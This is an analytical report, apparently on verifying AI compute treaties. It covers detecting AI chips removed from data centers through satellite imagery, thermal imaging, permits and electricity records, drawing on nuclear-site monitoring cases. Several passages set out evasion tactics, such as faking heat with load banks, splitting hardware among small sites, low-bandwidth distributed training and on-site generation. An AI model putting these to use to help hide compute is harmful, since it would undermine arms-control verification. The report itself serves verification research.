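Three outside analysts told CBS News that the roofs probably hid an effort to examine or recover whatever had survived. They did not think Iran was rebuilding the plants, and the electrical system at Natanz still appeared to be destroyed. A roof can also keep rain off contaminated rubble, but Iran offered no explanation. Hilotin reported in *Satellite images show surge in construction at Iran's deeply buried Pickaxe Mountain* that in September 2026 the IAEA still could not return to the bombed sites or verify Iran's uranium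 stock. The images show when the roofs covered the rubble, but nobody has publicly established what, if anything, crews removed from under them.

### What might change outside a data center

Someone emptying a data center would have little reason to copy the most conspicuous work at Parchin and Lavizan-Shian. Crews may scrape soil to remove nuclear traces, but AI chips leave no comparable residue, so the owner could leave the building, yard and pavement unchanged. Roofs are more relevant because a canopy over a loading dock would hide crates just as well as the roofs at Natanz and Isfahan hid rubble.

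The uses in the table below are inferences from how a removal would work, since no documented case exists to test them against.

| Change outside | How it could help a removal | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Opened wall or wider door | Crews can bring out racks faster | Installation of larger machines, repairs, an extension |
| Crane | Lifts racks from an upper floor, or cooling equipment from the roof | Construction, routine replacement of rooftop equipment |
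| New covered loading area | Hides crates and shows less of each truck | Protection from rain and sun, more deliveries |
| Missing backup generators | Owner reuses them at the new site | Repair, replacement, stricter pollution limits |
| Missing chillers | Owner reuses them at the new site | Failure, or a change to another cooling system |
| New gravel road or gate | Gives trucks a second way out | Construction traffic, fire access, new parking |
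| Fence or screen around a yard | Blocks the view from the ground | Security, dust and noise control |

An owner may not need any of these changes. The racks came in through the existing doors and can leave the same way, so opened walls and cranes would be unusual in a single-story data hall.

The hidden destination would also need power and cooling equipment. An owner who could not buy new generators quickly or discreetly might be tempted to move the old ones. The 550 GB200 racks that hold 100,000 H100-equivalents draw about 66 megawatts. If each backup generator supplied 2.5 megawatts, the owner would need 27 of them just for the racks. Moving one generator per truck would increase the removal from about 40 truckloads to nearly 70.

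The missing generators would also be far easier to detect than the trucks. A generator the size of a 12-meter shipping container covers about 40 by 8 pixels at 30-centimeter resolution, and its empty pad would stay visible until the owner replaced the generator. If a verifier ordered one image a week and half were cloudy, the chance of no clear view in eight weeks would be 0.5⁸, or about 0.4 percent, assuming the weather varied independently from week to week.

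A covered loading area is a harder problem because the owner can build it long before the removal. An image would show the new roof, but it would not look suspicious at the time, and a year later it would look like a normal part of the site.

Images taken during construction can help analysts recognize later alterations. The Federation of American Scientists points out that foundations visible before the roof goes on may show how the owner plans to arrange the racks. Similar images could record the original doors and loading docks, much as early images of Yongbyon recorded a floor that crews later buried.

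Comparing images has already exposed a doubtful claim about a data center. On 21 April 2025, the developer Khazna said that the steel structures of its site in Ajman were complete. The Federation compared the announcement with an image from 3 April, which showed unfinished foundations. In the August image, the steel was still only nearing completion. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the images gave analysts independent grounds to question the claim. A claim about the machines inside would be much harder to check this way.

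### The gas turbines in Memphis

The clearest example of equipment leaving a data center involves generators at Colossus, the AI company xAI's data center in Memphis. Colossus used natural gas turbines to supplement power from the grid. The Federation says that xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024. Photographs taken from a commissioned aircraft in the spring of 2025 showed 35, which the Federation calls a clear violation of the permits.

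After residents complained, xAI began dismantling the extra turbines. By July it had approval for 15 permanent turbines. A satellite image from 19 October showed 12 turbines, so at least 23 of the original 35 were no longer where the aircraft had photographed them. The Federation concluded that xAI was staying within its limit.

This count worked under favorable conditions. The turbines stood outdoors in neat rows, and each had a large air inlet and an exhaust stack that looks circular from above. Analysts could tell them apart from the smaller, box-shaped backup generators. They could also compare their count with a legal limit. xAI was removing the turbines because of public pressure, so it had no reason to hide the work. The images were taken more than six months apart, so they could confirm that the turbines had gone but not show when each one left.

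The same case shows why missing power equipment is poor evidence that chips have left. The local utility was already supplying 150 megawatts to Colossus and expected to add another 150 in the fall of 2025, so xAI was getting more power from the grid in the same year that it removed turbines. An analyst who looked only at the turbines might have concluded that the data center was shrinking, but the new substation visible in the October image was evidence against that.

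## Signs that the machines have stopped running

An owner has to switch servers off before removing them, and a hall of switched-off servers gives off very little heat. The trucks that take the servers away may be gone within a day, but the emptied hall stays cold until new machines arrive. An analyst who missed the trucks might therefore still notice that part of the site had stopped running.

### Where the electricity goes

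Servers turn almost all of their electricity into heat through resistance in their chips and wiring. The 550 GB200 racks in the earlier example draw about 66 megawatts at full load, so they give off about 66 megawatts of heat.

The cooling system moves this heat outdoors. In an investigation published by the Pulitzer Center, the Uruguayan journalism group Amenaza Roboto describes this process at a 12-megawatt data center in Pando. Water circulates through the server rooms, absorbs heat and flows to chillers, which cool it. Rows of fans then blow the heat outside. Many larger sites use cooling towers, which remove heat by evaporating water.

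One room at Pando also has four large rotating heat exchangers that use outside air when the weather is cool enough. Chillers provide any additional cooling needed. On a cold day, some chillers may therefore be idle while every server is running.

### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Epoch AI based its cooling model on the specifications of hundreds of products, which relate a unit's capacity to its fans and the floor space it takes up. To get from cooling capacity to electrical power, it calculates

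IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the facility's maximum power divided by its IT power. Epoch normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest operators, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others.

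Epoch counted seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Its model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, within 1% of the roughly 212 megawatts calculated from the water flow listed in a permit. With an overhead of 1.1, chosen here for illustration, the building could support about 191 megawatts of computing equipment and would draw about 230 megawatts in total.

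Most estimates are less precise. Product specifications suggest that a unit's true capacity could be half or twice the model's figure, depending on how the owner runs it. Epoch believes that 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It adjusted the model using some of the same reference data it checks against, so those checks probably overstate the model's accuracy at unfamiliar sites. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. When Epoch mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin, it estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

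The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's calculations for Colossus in Memphis gave a range of roughly 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published expected capacity of 300. Epoch's *Colossus 1*, updated in June 2026, combines the cooling model with company disclosures and regulatory filings and puts the IT power at 340 megawatts. The original range is wide enough to hide the removal of 100,000 H100 chips, whose servers draw up to 128 megawatts.

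A more precise model would not solve this problem, because it would still measure installed capacity, which stays the same when only the servers are removed.

A data center in Vineland, New Jersey, appears to have had cooling equipment but no running servers. SynMax, a company that sells monitoring of energy projects, flew a thermal drone over the site on 9 March 2026. According to SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026), a 50-megawatt building there had a reported opening date of October 2025, but the cooling units covering its roof were all cold. SynMax concluded that the building was not yet operating, though this is a vendor's claim and the company does not say how much heat its camera could have missed. An analyst who had only counted the cooling units would have had no reason to doubt that the building was in use.

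### Spinning fans and steam

A spinning cooling fan can leave colored fringes in a satellite image for the same reason that a moving truck leaves a colored smear in a Sentinel-2 image. The Pléiades-1B satellite, whose images are sharp enough to show large fans, records red, then blue, then green, according to Universe Magazine's *Google Earth photo accidentally captures SpaceX’s Starlink satellite*. If a fan turns twice a second, its blades move 72 degrees in a tenth of a second, so they appear in a different place in each color and leave fringes that a stationary fan would not.

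Epoch AI uses these fringes to judge whether a building is operating. Its *CoreWeave Chester VA* uses them as the evidence that one building at a Virginia site is running. Its *Meta Eagle Mountain* treats fringes on many fans, together with cars parked at the entrances, as strong evidence that two buildings are in use.

A few spinning fans are weak evidence that the machines are running. Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville* reports fringes, a sign of spinning, on a few fans but still lists the site at zero megawatts, because construction equipment and unfinished ground suggested that crews were still completing it. Workers may have been testing the fans. Epoch gives no error rate for any of these judgments.

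Fans are also a poor guide to how many servers are running. Ten fans at half speed move about as much air as five at full speed but use about a quarter of the electricity, because the power a fan needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed. An operator who has removed half the servers could therefore save money by slowing every fan instead of stopping half of them. The Federation of American Scientists points out that analysts can't determine fan speed from optical images. An operator could also leave the fans spinning over an empty hall at little cost, and wind can turn a fan that has no power.

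Steam is another visible sign, and Epoch AI's *Google Lancaster* treats it as clear evidence that two buildings were operating. Cooling towers release warm, moist air that forms a white plume when it meets colder air. On a hot, dry day the same tower may have no visible plume, and air-cooled chillers never produce one. An analyst could reasonably take steam as a sign that a hall is running, but its absence would be weak evidence of a shutdown without earlier images from similar weather for comparison.

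### Thermal images of data centers

Amenaza Roboto tried to separate the heat of running servers from the heat of the building itself. It used 32,861 free surface temperature readings of the Pando area from the American Landsat satellites to compare the years before construction (2000 to 2013) with the years of operation (2017 to 2025). A nearby post office depot and textile warehouse served as controls because neither had industrial cooling.

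The site warmed by 2.1°C relative to its surroundings. About 0.2°C of this was a background trend. Most of the rest came from replacing vegetation with a building and pavement, and only an estimated 0.32°C came from the servers and their cooling. The pattern around the building supported this result. Temperatures fell steadily with distance from the warehouses but stayed nearly level for the first 150 meters around the data center, where the cooling equipment blew out hot air.

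Even an empty building gets warm in the sun, so analysts need to separate server heat from solar heating. A Pulitzer Center article describes a March 2026 preprint that reported an average temperature increase of 2°C around data centers. Critics objected that the preprint had not separated server heat from the effect of roofs and pavement, so an analyst could not use its figure to tell a working hall from an empty one.

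The Pando result is an average over many years, and a verifier would need an answer within days. One of its four server rooms was empty when the journalists visited. If the effect is proportional to the load, clearing one of the three working rooms would lower the temperature by about 0.11°C. To detect a drop of d degrees when each reading has a random error of σ, an analyst who wants the drop to be at least twice its standard error needs

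n = 8σ²/d²

clear images before the change and the same number after it. If σ is 1°C, a plausible value for a single Landsat reading, n is about 660. The two Landsat satellites together pass about every eight days, so collecting the images would take more than 14 years on each side of the removal. Even a complete shutdown would need 78 images, or about 20 months of clear passes, on each side.

Large AI data centers give off a lot of heat, and newer thermal satellites can pick out individual pieces of equipment. The British company SatVu used its sharper images to study a bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas. It claims that such images can reveal when only part of a campus is drawing power and, in a separate statement, that they show which substations and cooling systems are under load. These are a vendor's claims, and neither statement gives an error rate or compares the images with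 meter readings. A bitcoin mine is a reasonable stand-in for an AI data center because it also runs racks of processors around the clock, but an image of a working site doesn't establish how well the method detects a shutdown.

### What thermal images revealed at Yongbyon

Analysts have tested thermal images more thoroughly at North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear complex. *Enhancing Understanding of Yongbyon Through Thermal Imagery*, from CSIS's Korea project, Beyond Parallel, compared 29 Landsat images from January 2022 to March 2024 with what the United Nations and other sources had reported about operations there. It adjusted the temperatures for season and looked for buildings warmer than their surroundings.

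Beyond Parallel found no strong heat signal at a time when the two reactors were known to be off, but several images also showed little or no heat while at least one was running. Heat could take hours or days to build up enough for Landsat to detect, and a reactor at low power might never produce a clear signal.

The uranium enrichment plant is more like a data center, since its halls contain many machines that run continuously. UN experts assessed that it operated without interruption from at least February 2022 to February 2024. Beyond Parallel's monthly lists for those 25 months show a strong heat signal in 11 and a weak or indistinguishable one in 13. An analyst who took a weak signal to mean a shutdown would have been wrong in about half of those months.

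The plant showed no strong warmth in December, January or February. Its dark roofs absorb sunlight, so some of the warmth in other months may have come from the sun instead of the machines. The UN's assessments also relied on evidence from outside the plant, and no inspector was there to confirm them.

Sharper images have given better results. Researchers at Stanford University began an experiment comparing thermal images with optical ones and other open sources after SatVu launched its first thermal satellite, HotSat-1, in 2023. Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024) reports that the researchers confirmed a dormant North Korean reactor was now likely operational. It does not name the reactor or give an error rate for the method.

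SatVu's *Use case* (2024) describes a similar change at Yongbyon. The company's thermal image from 28 October 2023 showed limited heat at the site. On 23 November and 6 December, both reactors were warm and warm water was flowing into the river. 38 North, a website that specializes in North Korea, also used thermal images in *North Korea's Pursuit of an ELWR* (2024) to study the newer reactor, the Experimental Light Water Reactor. It cited the warm water and heat at the switchyard, where the electrical equipment stands. Optical images supported the finding. In *North Korea's Experimental Light-Water Reactor (ELWR) is Possibly Operating*, Lewis and Schmerler used 58 consecutive images taken over 73 days, all of which showed a large discharge.

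A reactor can also run while its building looks cold. Daily NK's *Mystery at Yongbyon* describes a Landsat image from 21 December 2025 in which the older reactor appeared colder than the frozen river beside it, but melting ice along the bank indicated that the reactor was discharging cooling water. At a data center, too, analysts should look first at the equipment that releases heat, because an insulated roof may stay cold above a hall full of working servers.

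Analysts could use snow for a simple version of the same test. 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025) used melting snow as a sign of activity at the enrichment plant. After a snowfall at a data center campus, analysts could compare the cooling units of neighboring halls, which would have had the same weather. If snow had melted on all the other halls' units but lay undisturbed on one hall's, that hall was probably not running.

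### Electricity records

A meter reading would be better evidence than an image because it shows how much power a site uses. Removing 550 working GB200 racks would cut the computing equipment's demand by about 66 megawatts, and cooling would use less power too. At a site with 340 megawatts of IT power, that would be a drop of at least 19 percent if all the machines had been running at full load.

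Published figures rarely show how a site's power use changes from week to week. In May 2025, the Memphis utility announced that it was already supplying Colossus with 150 megawatts, 8 through an older substation and 142 through a new one. The Federation of American Scientists reasonably used these numbers to check its estimates of substation size. But they describe how much power the utility supplies or plans to supply, and would not reveal a drop in use during a particular week.

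A site's own generators also make its meter readings harder to interpret. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, reports that Colossus started up in September 2024, four months after the first mobile generators arrived. A utility's meter does not count electricity that generators produce on the customer's side. If the owner switched from grid power to generators, the reading would fall while the servers kept running. An owner who removed servers and shut down generators at the same time could keep the reading steady. A verifier would need fuel records or generator readings as well as the utility's, and a rival state is unlikely to get any of these without an agreement or a spy.

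### What a cold hall could mean

One thermal image can't show whether a hall is cold because its owner has emptied it, the servers are switched off, the power has failed or crews are doing maintenance. The events around the cold period might show this, but the patterns in the table are inferences that nobody appears to have tested at a data center.

| Why the hall is cold | Before | During | Afterwards |
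|---|---|---|---|
| The owner removed the servers | Heat falls shortly before outdoor loading begins | Trucks visit the dock | Heat returns only after new machines arrive |
| The servers are idle and switched off | No unusual work outside | Little activity | Heat returns without deliveries |
| Power or cooling equipment failed | Heat falls suddenly, perhaps in several halls | Repair crews work on the substation or chillers | Heat returns after the repair |
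| Crews are doing maintenance | Materials and contractors arrive | Work moves from one section to another | Heat returns in stages |

A hall that is still warm when the trucks leave probably still contains some of its servers. If it went cold two days earlier, the crew had time to drain and pack the racks. To establish the order of events, the analyst would need thermal images taken close to the time of the shutdown, as well as optical or radar images of the loading dock.

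An idle but switched-on server still draws a lot of power, so a completely cold hall suggests that someone has cut the power. A warm substation beside it would not show that the hall still has power, because the substation may also serve other halls.

How long a site stays cold can help explain why it stopped running. 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2024) reports that the older reactor was not discharging water on 4 April 2024 but had resumed by 29 April. The analysts thought this suggested refueling. Maintenance was also possible, but they suspected the gap was longer than maintenance would need. Construction materials and vehicles had stood outside the reactor in the preceding weeks, so the analysts could not be certain even with several kinds of evidence.

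A longer shutdown can be just as ambiguous. In *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site*, Burkhard and Bridges (2025) found that the lack of water discharge was consistent with the IAEA's view that the newer reactor had probably been off since early August. The lack of discharge is evidence that the reactor stopped, but it doesn't show why.

At a data center, the most reassuring sign would be heat returning without any deliveries, which would suggest that the machines had never left. But waiting for that sign could take too long, because a genuine repair might keep a hall cold for a month, and a party with 1,000 hidden H100s could finish a prohibited training run well within that time.

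### When a hall stays warm after chips leave

A warm hall doesn't prove that all its chips are still there. Suppose a site has N identical servers, each using an average fraction u of its full power p. The total heat is

H = Nup

If the owner removes a fraction f of the servers and moves their work to the others, the heat stays the same as long as the remaining machines can handle the extra work, which requires f to be no larger than 1 − u. A site that normally runs at 80 percent of full power could therefore lose 20 percent of its servers without any drop in heat. It would also do the same amount of work, so its customers might not notice.

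The owner could also produce heat deliberately. Engineers test new data centers with load banks, which are large electric heaters that stand in for servers. Replacing the 66 megawatts of heat from 550 GB200 racks would use 1,584 megawatt-hours of electricity a day. At an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour, that would cost about $95,000 a day, which is small compared with the racks' value of about $1.7 billion. Beyond Parallel warns that North Korea could use thermal camouflage or change its operations to reduce the heat that satellites detect. A data center owner would instead need to produce heat, which is easier than hiding it.

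Heat can also come from something other than the activity analysts are looking for. 38 North's *North Korea's Yongbyon Facility* (2017) reported elevated heat at the newer reactor in December 2016 and January 2017, years before the reactor is thought to have started. 38 North suggested that workers might have been heating pipes to stop them from freezing. Beyond Parallel's finding of no false alarms in 2022–24 may therefore not hold for other periods, or for buildings that need heating in winter.

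No published test appears to establish how large a partial removal must be to stand out from normal changes in load and weather. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst estimates a site's heat from single images, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 15 percent of their average. With one image before a removal and one after, the heat would have to fall by 42 percent to exceed twice the standard error of the difference. With ten images on each side, a fall of about 13 percent would be enough. These figures assume that the errors are independent. A change of season or a new kind of computing job could shift all the later estimates together, and averaging would not correct for that.

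At a site with 340 megawatts of IT power running at full load, 13 percent is about 45 megawatts. To stay just below that amount, an owner could remove about 35,000 H100s in older servers, or about 68,000 H100-equivalents in GB200 racks, which produce less heat for the same computing power. In just over eight hours, even the 35,000 H100s could complete a training run prohibited under the ban proposed by Scher and colleagues, long before the analyst had ten images to average.

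## Finding the place the hardware went to

If the owner wants to use chips removed from a data center, the new site needs electricity and cooling, and it gives off the heat that the old site no longer does. Analysts therefore have another chance to detect the removal, but unlike with the old site, they don't know where to point the satellite.

### Storing the chips or running them

An owner could store the hardware in a warehouse for a while. Switched-off chips give off no heat, and the building needs no chillers, generators or substation. The 550 GB200 racks in the earlier example would fit in 2,200 square meters if each crated rack took up 2 square meters and the aisles doubled the space. The 40 truckloads would look normal at a warehouse, and satellites would have nothing more to detect until the owner moved the racks again.

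Stored chips can't train a model, but storage may suit an owner who expects the inspectors to leave or the agreement to collapse. Waiting could also make the chips more useful. If training methods kept improving threefold each year, a chip taken out of storage after two years could do the work that nine such chips do today.

The owner needs about 66 megawatts to run the racks, for the computers alone. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. A new destination would therefore probably be under construction well before the removal, so an analyst should search images and records from the year or two before the removal as well as later ones.

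The racks could also go to a known data center. Epoch AI now estimates that Colossus 2 in Memphis holds 1.475 million H100-equivalents, so another 100,000 would add less than 7 percent. Estimates based on cooling equipment are too rough to detect such a small increase, so only a count inside the building would reveal it.

### How small a site has to be to blend in

Koopmanschap and Barten asked what would distinguish data centers of four sizes from ordinary buildings. They concluded that satellites can find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts, if the owner is not hiding them. Below that size, detection quickly becomes harder.

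A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but its computers fit in a building of only about 2,000 square meters. Buildings that small rarely have cooling towers. In the United States, 3 percent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts.

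A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes also found on the roofs of hospitals and hotels. A site with 100 fits inside a 12-meter container. Its outdoor condensers look like those of packaged air conditioning, which is used in 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Cooling equipment outside | Ordinary sites that look or draw power alike | Chance of detection without concealment |
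|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 100 MW | Large chiller plants or cooling towers | Smelters, large cryptocurrency mines | High |
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or water-cooled chillers | Factories, hospital and university campuses | Fairly high |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | Low |
| 100 | about 100 kW | Ordinary condensers | Millions of commercial buildings | Very low |

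Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia, China, that is close to the largest size in the table. Epoch estimates, partly from satellite images and partly from company disclosures, that the site holds 81,000 H100-equivalents and has 170 megawatts of IT power. Analysts can evidently study a site of that size there, but Huawei was not hiding its existence.

Electricity records have a similar limit, because paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines draw the same kind of high, steady load as data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite 137 American cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 each. A hidden AI data center drawing 66 megawatts could be mistaken for one of them. If it drew only 1 megawatt, an analyst might have to sort through as many as 30,000 data centers worldwide, plus all the other businesses with a steady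 load.

With more efficient chips, a party can hide more computing power below the 10-megawatt limit. Koopmanschap and Barten base their figures on H100s, but 10 megawatts can run 83 GB200 racks, or about 15,000 H100-equivalents. At Horinger, which uses Huawei's less efficient Ascend chips, the same power supports fewer than 5,000. A party with the newest Nvidia hardware could therefore hide about three times as much computing power as one with Ascend chips in a site of the same size.

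These estimates all assume that nobody is hiding the site. An owner can generate electricity on site to avoid utility records, or put the machines underground. Drones and aircraft could get a closer view than satellites, but a state can close its airspace. Sensors that pick up vibrations from pumps and fans could help confirm a suspected underground site, but someone has to place them nearby, and the owner can dampen the vibrations. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents difficult to conceal, but they conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000.

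### The test behind the 10-megawatt limit

The limit comes only from Joshua Clymer's Data Center Classifier (2025), a program for recognizing data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

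Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many large data centers were in the sample, and the strength of the evidence from the classifier's perfect score on them depends heavily on that number. If there were ten, a classifier that misses a quarter of large sites would still find them all about 6 percent of the time. If there were 100, a perfect score would be strong evidence that the classifier misses no more than about 3 percent. The four misses are also a small sample, since a classifier that finds half of all small sites would miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time.

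The sample had no data centers between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the test can't show where in that range detection starts to fail. This gap matters because 10,000 H100-equivalents in GB200 racks draw about 6.6 megawatts.

Koopmanschap and Barten also don't report how often the program misclassified other buildings as data centers. In a country with 100,000 industrial buildings, a false alarm rate of 1 percent would leave people to check 1,000 buildings that aren't data centers.

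They acknowledge that their limit depends on one analysis. They think it shows that detection is possible at 10 megawatts, but not that smaller sites are undetectable. More effort might reveal smaller ones, and intelligence agencies may have methods that public researchers lack.

Recognizing a data center in an image is also easier than finding one in a whole country. Epoch AI warns that it may miss many data centers below 100 megawatts, which is ten times Koopmanschap and Barten's limit. Its searches often start with a lead. After The New York Times reported on Amazon data centers in Mississippi, Epoch's researchers looked through images of Madison County, noticed a large cleared area, and recognized the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. Someone hiding a data center would try to avoid news coverage and could choose an unfamiliar design.

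### Splitting the hardware among several sites

An owner with 100,000 H100-equivalents could divide them among n smaller buildings. If each building has an independent chance p of detection, the chance that a verifier finds at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula as for repeated satellite passes. On average, the verifier finds a share p of the hardware. The detection chances in this table are invented to show the effect of splitting.

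| Sites | H100-equivalents at each | Power for GB200 racks at each | Chance of finding a given site | Chance of finding at least one | Average share of hardware found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 66 MW | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 6.6 MW | 20% | 89% | 20% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.66 MW | 1% | 63% | 1% |

With ten sites, the verifier would still probably find at least one, but would miss an average of 80 percent of the hardware. How much this helps the owner depends on what follows the first discovery. If it leads to sanctions or a wider search, ten sites are almost as risky as one. Sites may also share suppliers, staff or a network operator, so investigators who find one could trace the others. Splitting also has a drawback at the original site, since sending a separate truck to each of 100 destinations would take 100 trips instead of about 40.

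The sites can still work on the same model through distributed training. Each site processes its own share of the data, and the sites regularly combine their changes to the model's internal numbers. This traffic has to travel over longer links between sites, whereas within a single data center it stays on the internal network, where outsiders can't observe it.

Suppose a model has 100 billion internal numbers, each stored in two bytes. A full exchange is 200 gigabytes. If the sites exchange updates after every ten-second training step, each needs to send 160 gigabits per second, which requires a very fast connection. If they exchange updates only once every 500 steps, the average falls to 0.32 gigabits per second, which an ordinary business fiber line can carry. Less frequent exchanges may make training less efficient, but the traffic is much less conspicuous. Koopmanschap and Barten list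 this kind of low-bandwidth training among the trends that will make limits on computing power harder to enforce.

Whether a cheat needs distributed training depends on the limit on training compute. Under the limit proposed by Scher and colleagues, 100 H100s in one container could complete a prohibited run in about four months, and even a perfect search for 10-megawatt sites would miss it. *A Narrow Path* proposes a higher limit, which 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to reach. To finish sooner, an owner would have to build a larger site, which satellites could probably find, or link several small ones.

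### Records that could connect the two sites

Public and commercial records can reveal preparations at a destination or show that hardware has gone missing from its last known location. They can also give analysts an address to photograph, which greatly narrows the search.

| Record | What it could show | When it arrives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and air-quality permits | Address, owner, number of buildings, size of generators | Usually before construction | Some are not online, and plans change |
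| Grid connection plans | A large new demand and its rough location | Usually before the site opens | The owner can generate electricity on site |
| Company reports and statements | Power capacity, sometimes the number of chips | When the company chooses, often after the event | Companies can stay silent |
| Customs records | Importer, type and quantity of goods | Days to months after a shipment | A move within one country leaves none |
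| Procurement records | Orders for chillers, transformers or coolant equipment | Often before the chips move | Buyers can use intermediaries |
| Job advertisements | Town, employer and skills needed | Shortly before or after opening | The owner can transfer existing staff |
| Ship tracks | Route, port calls and dates | Almost immediately, if the ship is transmitting | They don't reveal what is in a container |

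Analysts have used permits, grid announcements and company statements to study real data centers. The table's entries for procurement and job advertisements are inferred from what a new site would need, and its timings are approximate.

Permits are especially useful because they can contain details that images don't show. Data centers normally need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and Epoch AI uses these to learn how many generators the owner plans to install and how powerful they are. The generators' total capacity often approximates the site's peak power, though this is becoming less reliable at the largest data centers. Some applications also include blueprints. But a military site might not file a public permit.

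Company documents can be more direct. A 2024 report by the developer Crusoe gave the power capacity and number of chips for the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas. Epoch compared six sources on the site and got estimates of 139 to 190 megawatts per building, then settled on 147. Even with a cooperative developer, the estimates for one building differed by up to 51 megawatts, which is nearly enough to power the 550 racks.

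A record from a suspected destination is stronger evidence when it matches what is missing from the origin. Suppose 550 GB200 racks disappear from a declared site, and an analyst finds a permit for 27 generators of 2.5 megawatts each at a factory owned by the same company. The generators' total capacity is about right for the missing racks, and the common owner gives investigators a reason to visit. But the factory may just be expanding. Matching serial numbers on racks inside the factory would be much stronger evidence.

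If the owner sends hardware abroad by sea, monitors may be able to track the ship. Large commercial vessels carry Automatic Identification System (AIS) transponders, which broadcast their identity and position. If a crew switches the transponder off, a radar satellite may still detect the ship. Monitors already combine radar images with AIS data to enforce sanctions and fishing rules (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*). For a container ship, a suspicious track would at most suggest which port to investigate, because the server racks could be in any of thousands of containers.

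Teague and colleagues considered whether a state could hide a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed, and found that building and maintaining it would be easier to detect than running it. They estimate that it would need 75 to 100 sealed pods and 150 to 200 megawatts. At depths of around 35 meters, moving seawater would usually spread the heat too widely for satellites to notice, and underwater microphones would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometers to hear the site. But the state would need a shipyard to make the pressure vessels and a ship to lay the power cable, and perhaps only 20 to 30 ships worldwide can lay one that large. Ships would also have to return repeatedly for repairs. During one 54-day training run on 16,384 H100s, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. Teague and colleagues think a state would find it easier to disguise a data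 center as an ordinary industrial building on land.

### How much hardware the records miss

Public records still don't show where a large share of the world's AI hardware is, although that share is shrinking. Epoch AI's data center database began with 13 American sites. In November 2025 it covered an estimated 15 percent of the AI computing power that manufacturers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. A year later it listed 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46 percent on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent.

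That leaves between 21 and 70 percent of the world's AI computing power at places outside the database. Most of it is probably not hidden. Coverage tripled in about a year because a small nonprofit looked for more sites, which suggests that many of the missing ones just haven't been catalogued yet. But a verifier would have to identify these ordinary sites before it could pick out a hidden one.

More is known about who owns AI chips than about where the chips are. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to their owners. Their figures appear to be in H100-equivalents rather than individual chips, since ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives Epoch's world total as 20 million H100-equivalents.

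These figures can't reveal a removal, because Epoch AI doesn't track individual chips. Its *FAQ* explains that Epoch divides estimated sales among owners using company earnings, analysts' estimates and media reports. If an owner trucked 550 racks to another building, the estimates would stay the same. Errors in the totals can also be larger than the amount of hardware in a large hidden site. Epoch AI's *Changelog* describes an error, corrected in April 2026, that had overstated the "Other" owners' holdings by about 1 million H100-equivalents, roughly as much as Koopmanschap and Barten expect to stay untraced.

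Smugglers can move large amounts of hardware out of a known supply chain without leaving a public record of where it went. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. The central estimate is 660,000, about eight times the computing power at Horinger.

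Epoch reached this range in two ways. It first added up alleged cases of diverted or missing chips, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It assumed that public cases covered between 10 and 80 percent of the total, with a median of 25 percent, though a footnote gives the upper end as 60 percent. This assumption is one of the weakest parts of the estimate because it draws partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch made a second estimate from the number of dealers in China and how much each sold. The two central figures, 530,000 and 700,000, were fairly close.

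One of the largest alleged cases came from comparing two figures that would not have been suspicious separately. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 across the company's sites. The comparison does not show where the missing chips, roughly 50,000, were, and some could have been in transit or storage.

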